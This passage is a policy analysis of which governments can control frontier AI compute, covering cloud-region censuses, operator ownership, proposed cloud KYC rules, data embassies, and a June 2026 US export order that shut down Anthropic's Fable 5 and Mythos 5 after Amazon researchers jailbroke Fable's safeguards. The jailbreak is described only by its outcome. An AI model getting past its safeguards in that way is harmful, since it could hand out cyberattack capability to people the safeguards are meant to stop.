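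The type of chip varied even more. Nine regions offered the H100, then the newest chip, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Leaving aside the two big powers, Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups. Fifteen "Compute North" countries had the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, which are good enough for training. Thirteen "Compute South" countries had only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for running finished models. All the others formed a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in the public cloud. A government in the first group could demand an audit before a developer trains a model on its soil. A government in the second group could decide which models run locally, and one in the desert could do neither.

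Experts whom the group interviewed said that cloud companies concentrate their best chips in the United States because developers can send training jobs there with little loss of performance. They said chips for inference are more spread out because services such as voice assistants need to be near their users to respond quickly. Many host states could therefore make a model slower for the people near them, but few could interrupt its training.

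The census counts each region once, whether it has a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out Google's TPUs and the private data centres of companies such as Meta. As a result, it doesn't show how concentrated compute is. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, which together had just under half of the regions in the census. The OECD now updates the count automatically in *AI compute*, but cloud companies still don't disclose how many chips they have in each place.

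In 2023, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and none of the listed chips. CNAS now lists a cloud in Abu Dhabi, run by Oracle, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's much newer Blackwell chips. According to S&P Global (2026), Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates together have 16 cloud regions, up from seven in 2021.

### Whose territory, whose company, whose chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the census in *AI Compute Sovereignty* with nine cloud companies that have about 70% of the world market. For each country, they asked how much AI compute is on its territory, which country the owners of those data centres come from, and which country the chip makers come from. These questions closely match the three grounds for authority, and the answers to them differ a great deal.

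The new census found 225 cloud regions, and the 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the EU 27. Twenty-four of the countries had some chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips for inference. iAfrica reports that Germany had seven regions with AI chips, Singapore six, and South Africa, South Korea and Australia four each. Brazil was the only South American country with any.

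Sorting the same 132 regions by owner rather than location changes the ranking. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States, so American companies must have run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere. The EU had slightly more regions on its territory than the United States, but European companies ran very few. American companies owned three of South Africa's four regions, and a Chinese company owned the other. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres on their own soil that their own companies owned. The census leaves out smaller local firms, which makes other countries look a little more dependent on foreign companies than they are.

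On the third count, most of the chips come from Nvidia, and a government cannot easily end that dependence by building its own data centres. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments put public money into national compute, models or data. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A country that replaces an American cloud with its own data centre full of Nvidia chips no longer depends on the operator's home state, but it still depends on the chip maker's. The Decoder reports that the Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products.

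But control over chip supply acts slowly, because installed chips keep running, perhaps for years, after a government stops deliveries. Authority over a data centre's operator can affect chips that are already running, so for a government that wants to stop a particular system, who runs the world's data centres matters more than who supplied their chips.

### How much of the world's compute American companies operate

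Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this by searching for data centres in 193 countries. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. Chip counts are public for few of the projects, so the group used the money invested, $360 billion in all, as a proxy for compute. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, but not if it only sold hardware or lent money.

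| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | under 1% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but those they run are big. Their share of investment rises to 56% among projects that mention AI. Share of investment is a more useful figure than share of projects for frontier systems, because these systems need very large sites.

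The group then combined its result with an estimate that 54% of the capacity of the world's large cloud data centres is in the United States. American law reaches those through territory, and it reaches 48% of the other 46% through the operators:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate the US government has some legal claim to about 76% of the world's compute, or 80% using the figure for AI projects.

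Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators behind over a third of the investment. Identifying them could raise the estimate but not lower it, because the American share would stay at 48% even if they were all foreign. If they were all American, that share would be 84% and the worldwide total about 93%. If they resembled the known operators, three-quarters of whose investment is American, the worldwide total would be about 88%.

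Data centres missing from the record could lower the American share, because Chinese projects often go unreported and few of them would have American operators. If, for illustration, the true investment outside the United States was a third larger than the group recorded, and all of the missing part was Chinese, the American share of that investment would fall from 48% to 36% and the worldwide share from 76% to about 71%. That is still a large majority, so the broad conclusion would still hold. The exact percentage deserves little weight because it combines a share of capacity with a share of investment and includes data centres that had not yet been built.

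The figures for other countries are less reliable. The paper states that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment outside the United States, but this seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the paper's table gives about 49%. Confirmed domestic operators account for only 11%, or about 15% if those Chinese companies count as domestic. However, many of the unknown operators could be local firms too obscure for the international press to cover. Foreign companies therefore often operate a country's data centres, but the figures don't establish that domestic operators are rare.

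According to the CNAS index, governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, and the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% within a few months.

### Using cloud companies as inspectors

Heim and colleagues proposed a way for governments to use their authority over operators routinely instead of in emergencies. Cloud companies would work for the regulator by protecting models from theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, checking that customers are doing what they claim, and cutting off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

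The proposal relies on information that cloud companies mostly have already. To send a bill, a company has to know how many chips a customer had and for how long. Multiplying the chips' top speed by the time and by a typical rate of use gives an upper estimate of the customer's calculations:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak for 90 days to reach that threshold. With Nvidia's published speed for 16-bit calculations, the same formula gives about 38,000. Very few customers use that many chips on either estimate, and a cloud company would know who they are. Power use and the traffic between chips can also help distinguish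 training from inference.

The method can't show what data a developer trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless the cloud company looks at the customer's code. Some chips have a sealed area that could one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technique was unproven at this scale when Heim and colleagues wrote. A customer could also split its training between several cloud companies so that none of them sees a total large enough to report. Where the developer and the operator are the same company, as at Google, the company would be inspecting itself. Heim and colleagues want outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers in such cases.

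If it worked, the scheme would bring a government much closer to being able to choose who runs frontier AI, because only operators can continuously check who is using the machines. However, the US government lacked the legal basis for it in 2024. It could make cloud companies cut off foreign customers with a pattern of malicious hacking, but it had no explicit power to make them stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that the model might be dangerous later, and no comparable power over American customers. Heim and colleagues concluded that Congress would probably have to pass new laws. They also warned that if one country acted alone, customers could move to places with less oversight.

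The plan then lost much of its basis. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in March AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted.

Part of the idea has since returned through export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to companies with ties to China and certain other countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), chip suppliers must now ask who a foreign data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This is much like the record keeping and verification that Heim and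 colleagues imagined, enforced by the threat of losing access to chips. But the rule is meant to keep out one group of foreign customers, and it doesn't require an American cloud company to check what an American developer is doing on machines in the United States.

Other countries have begun keeping such records. Norway, for example, requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note.

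### Four cases

The three grounds can all belong to one government or to several. The table shows four arrangements. In every row, Taiwan and the Netherlands could also disrupt the supply of new chips, through TSMC and ASML.

| Case | Who can halt the machines | Who can compel the firm that uses them | Who can withhold chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firm in Texas | United States | United States | United States |
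| American firm in the Gulf | Host state, on site; United States, through the firm | United States; host state, for local staff and assets | United States |
| Chinese firm renting in Malaysia | Malaysia, on site; the operator's home state, through the operator | China | United States |
| European firm on an American-owned cloud in Europe | Host state, on site; United States, through the operator | The firm's home state and the EU | United States |

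In Texas, the United States has all three kinds of authority. The argument from location works best here because no foreign government can protect the company and most of the largest sites are in the United States. American officials may still lack the statutes to use that authority, and American courts can stop them.

In the Gulf, the US and the host country can each stop a system running in a data centre, but neither can easily keep it running alone. At Oracle's cloud in Abu Dhabi, for example, the Emirati government could send in the police, but it would then have the chips without Oracle's engineers or replacement chips from Nvidia. The US government could order Oracle to shut down the service, but the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi. In general, each additional government with authority over a data centre seems to add another that can stop a system there, and to make it harder for any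 one of them to decide who runs it.

Authority is most divided in Malaysia. Renting Nvidia servers in South-East Asia has become a common way for Chinese companies to get computing power that they can't import, Taiwan's United Daily News reports. China can give orders to the company renting the servers but has no authority over the data centre. Malaysia does, though it usually knows little about the model running there. The United States may have no connection with either company, only with the chips, and until recently that wasn't enough for it to regulate the rental. As late as January 2026, the Commerce Department didn't consider renting out cloud computing to be an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule changed this for large rentals, so an operator in Malaysia may now need an American licence to serve a Chinese customer.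 An operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips has less reason to apply for one.

The European case worries governments in Europe because somebody in Seattle can turn off the machines even if the firm, its customers and the building are all European. Other countries also depend on American operators, and the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud exports. American companies have responded with special products. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, and promised to separate it physically and logically from its other regions. If European staff can run such a site with no connection to the United States, Washington can no longer quickly shut it down remotely, but it keeps its authority over the parent company, which could stop sending software updates and hardware. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial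 Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed these products and found that they can increase domestic control but often only change the form of the customer's dependence.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes a more direct approach. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location, and aims to keep non-European companies from running the cloud for sensitive work. For such work, this would remove the operator's foreign home state from the fourth row of the table but leave the last column unchanged.

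### Data embassies

A host state can also choose to give up some of its authority by hosting another country's "data embassy". In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases in a data centre there, in case an attack or a disaster destroyed the originals. Luxembourg promised to treat the premises much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission.

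Some Gulf states have tried to attract foreign customers by letting foreign law govern data stored in their data centres. Under a Bahraini decree of 2018, data that foreign customers store in Bahrain's data centres can fall under the law of the customer's own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would go further. One kind of site would serve a foreign government and have protections set by treaty. Another would let a commercial operator host foreign customers under foreign law, with Saudi courts helping to carry out foreign court orders. Such arrangements appeal to AI developers because they could use cheap Gulf electricity without exposing their model weights to local courts.

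Such an arrangement can make a host's promise more credible, because breaking it would mean breaking a treaty and frightening away other customers. But the host still has physical power over the site, since the police, the electricity company and the owners of the cables answer to it, and it can also repeal the law. A data embassy doesn't weaken the other two grounds for authority either. If an American company operates the site with American chips, the US government has as much authority over it as before. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is a poor guide to how a commercial one would fare in a crisis, because it holds a friendly government's backups, which nobody in Luxembourg would gain much by seizing.

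### Seizure and attack

A host state that seized a data centre would immediately have the chips and could stop whatever was running on them. It might not get the model, because developers can encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues note that modern AI chips can shield a customer's code and data even from the cloud company. The state could run an open-weight model instead if it found enough engineers to operate the site. Over time, it would need spare parts and software from foreign companies whose governments might forbid the sale. The seizure would be far more serious if the state also obtained the weights in usable form, because it would then have its own copy of a frontier system, the machines to run it, and control over how it was used.

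A government with no legal authority over a data centre can still shut it down by destroying it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to regions outside the Middle East. Customers who could do so were able to resume their work there. Destroying enough data centres to stop a frontier developer would mean attacking the United States, where most of the large ones are.

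## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department eased the order for selected organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. The order is the clearest test so far of whether a government can stop a firm from offering a frontier system.

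### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The public could use Fable, which had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

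Some officials were already unhappy with Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

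On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. At about 1 p.m. the next day, according to the Anthropic source, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatening criminal and civil penalties, Business Standard reports. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

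Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States without permanent residence and many of Anthropic's engineers. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making American customers experience the order's effects. A developer that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, and the same order would have had a much smaller effect.

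### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's account, which Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the export control after Amodei refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

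Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the jailbreak as narrow. It had led Fable to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling Fable for this reason set a standard that would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

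Anthropic published more tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

The two sides agree that Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards and that Anthropic kept the models running until the letter came, but they disagree about how much the finding mattered. Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic. Anthropic ran its own tests, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise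 Intelligence, said the information was still far from dangerous, according to GeekWire. The government has published no technical evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the outlet could not establish why. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company.

Officials may have worried less about what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable than about what someone else might get. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On this view, getting even harmless material past Fable's safeguards is worrying, because the same safeguards also hold back much more dangerous abilities, which Haiku doesn't have. One official gave Axios a similar reason, saying other models were not a national security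 threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic has a reasonable answer to this. It had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as well, so that somebody who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. The company says Amazon's jailbreak reached only such material, and that no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's own testers rated Fable's original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

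### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It also supplied much of Anthropic's compute and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

Amazon's finding reached the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, almost by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan, who spoke to two sources familiar with Amazon. Andy Jassy, the company's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of what AI-assisted cyberattacks could do to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. A source told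 Politico that the government had already asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon will only say that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials before the order, according to Axios.

Nobody has shown that Jassy wanted the government to shut Fable down. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor, supplier and seller, although it also develops competing models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But the call probably made some difference, because the government had known about the release in advance and let it go ahead, then acted a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. The National Security Agency had already been asking for such controls, so the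 call may only have sped up something that part of the government wanted.

Amazon could have disconnected many of Anthropic's machines itself, but there is no report that it threatened to. If it had done so, Anthropic would still have had its other suppliers, whereas the order that followed Jassy's call made the model unavailable to every customer on every cloud.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, applies the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a rule listing the goods, software or technology that need a licence. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain transactions need a licence, effective immediately.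 Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations, as published by BIS, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

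Neither provision mentions chatbots. To keep a customer in Canada from using Fable, Commerce has to show that the regulations cover AI models, that letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it, and that a risk involving a few countries' intelligence services justifies restricting every foreigner.

The hardest question for the government is what counts as an export. The word ordinarily means sending something out of the country, but BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. If an engineer from India reads controlled designs in a California office, the law treats that as a shipment to India. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

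In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might be treating as the export: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak. Outputs might qualify because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could be such information.

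Export controls fit remote access much less well, because the customer sends a prompt and gets back an answer while the model stays on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

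Rozenshtein still called the legal authority "plausible", but said the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which was written with access to Lutnick's wording, is more sceptical. Lutnick had put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs, so the argument about dangerous outputs doesn't justify the order. BIS had also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

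The essay addresses the objection that giving customers access to a model may release its technology, because they could extract its abilities through distillation. This means asking the model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. But the regulations exempt object code even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The essay adds that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available.

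Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter was so badly written that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

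Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than they first appear to, because he too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. Once the letter was public, the sceptics had the stronger argument. Commerce had a good case for denying foreign nationals access to the weights but a weak one for denying foreign customers access to the chatbot, and the chatbot restriction was the one that mattered commercially. Anthropic complied with the broad reading anyway. A company that follows a narrow reading may face criminal charges if a court rejects it, and the court could take months to rule.

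### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 named American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but didn't mention Fable. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide on 1 July.

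Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return, as recorded in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

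According to Anthropic's account of the deal, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. It also promised dedicated staff for joint research and "a significant compute allocation" for the government's testing. Some of this continued work that the two sides had been doing for nearly two years, so not all of it resulted from the order.

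No court decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion, which makes software for litigators and has Canadian developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion claimed losing Fable did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic responded to the lawsuit by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate dispute, and negotiation was probably the faster way to get its best product back on sale.

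Congress asked questions but did not intervene. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in section 4817, and whether his department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At a hearing in July, Kessler said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve "is informed" letters.

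That makes the letter very fast, which is useful if a model really is dangerous, but it also leaves people who might have objected out of the decision. This strengthens the reply from influence, because an outsider can more easily sway officials when one department can act alone, in a day, without publishing its reasons.

### Control through the company's home state

Lutnick addressed his order to Anthropic. Nobody has reported a parallel order to Amazon, Google or any other company that runs Anthropic's machines, and the order would have had the same force if those machines had all been abroad. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services also had to wait for Anthropic to restore access. The government relied on its authority as Anthropic's home state and on the company's willingness to obey.

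The government stopped a firm from offering a frontier system, but the location of the data centres played no visible part, so the episode gives the argument from location less support than it might seem to. Location may still have mattered, because if Anthropic had refused, officials could have turned to the data centres' operators, nearly all of them American. Anthropic complied in under five hours, so nobody learned how well that would have worked.

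The location of the nearest data centre made no difference to customers abroad. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable, according to the MP Al Carns, and their government had no say in the decision. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, but the US government had no similar power over that model because its developer is Chinese.

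Under the order, Anthropic kept the weights, went on selling its other models, and remained free to train new ones. Some government agencies got access to Mythos as customers on 26 June, but officials could not run it themselves. Officials gained some influence over how Anthropic ran its models, but the company kept most of the power to direct them. Officials approved the list of organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic made Fable's safeguards stricter.

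Lutnick restricted only one firm, which falls short of the power to choose who runs frontier AI. But the effect spread to OpenAI without a second order. The White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the normal way to release models. "This is a de-facto licensing regime", one person told Axios, and Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread. Yet ten days before the letter, Trump had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing in an executive order on AI. An export control also can't restrict a developer that has only American staff and serves only verified Americans.

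It remains unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Officials said that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That explanation is consistent with the government's later request to OpenAI, but officials have not published the tests that would show where they set the threshold.

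Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, yet Amodei spent the weekend after the shutdown phoning officials and could not get the decision reversed. This counts against any version of the reply from influence in which a rich enough firm can ignore the state. But Jassy had reached the Treasury Secretary within a day to discuss a product his company had helped fund, and the government acted on the danger he described.

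## Checking what other legal powers a government could use

Export control is only one of the laws American officials can use against a developer. In February 2026, before the June order, the Pentagon took action against Anthropic under military purchasing laws and threatened to use a law from the Korean War era. The EU, China and American local governments also have their own powers. Few of these powers depend on where the computers are located.

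### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

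This kind of designation is a power the government has as a buyer. It lets the Defense Secretary quickly keep a supplier's products out of sensitive military systems, without first holding the hearing a contractor would normally get. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Hegseth went much further when he announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which supply most of Anthropic's compute, all have military contracts. If they had obeyed, Anthropic could have lost most of its compute without the government giving an order to any data centre. The formal designation that followed covered only military procurement, and in August the California court ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott.

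Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to go to two different courts, winning in one and losing in the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute before her, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them. Their whole justification was a four-page memo. Two days after writing it, its author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract and said "we are very close here". According to MeriTalk, Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

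On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on section 4713 of title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority also saw the dispute as a failed contract negotiation, not retaliation.

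Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the acts listed before it. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which supports the majority, but the list as a whole reads like a description of attacks. The majority's reading also has odd results. National Law Review's lawyers point out that the government could now designate a software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay.

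The military ban therefore remains in force, but the government-wide ban does not. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in military work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

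Anthropic warned the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the D.C. Circuit noted that investors' valuation of the company had since risen above $900 billion, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes a surge in public use of Claude. Losing one very large customer didn't stop the company from running a frontier system.

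The case also shows that the Pentagon already had much of the power to direct its own copy of Anthropic's model, a version called Claude Gov. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, the company can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down after delivery. Only a contract and any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model kept the Pentagon from using it for surveillance.

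### Compelling a firm to supply

Hegseth had also warned at the meeting on 24 February that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the two restrictions. Judge Lin later remarked that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also provides for loans and purchases, and for collecting information from industry. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. In October 2026 Trump used it to offer financial incentives for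 oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report the results of their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), until Trump revoked the underlying order.

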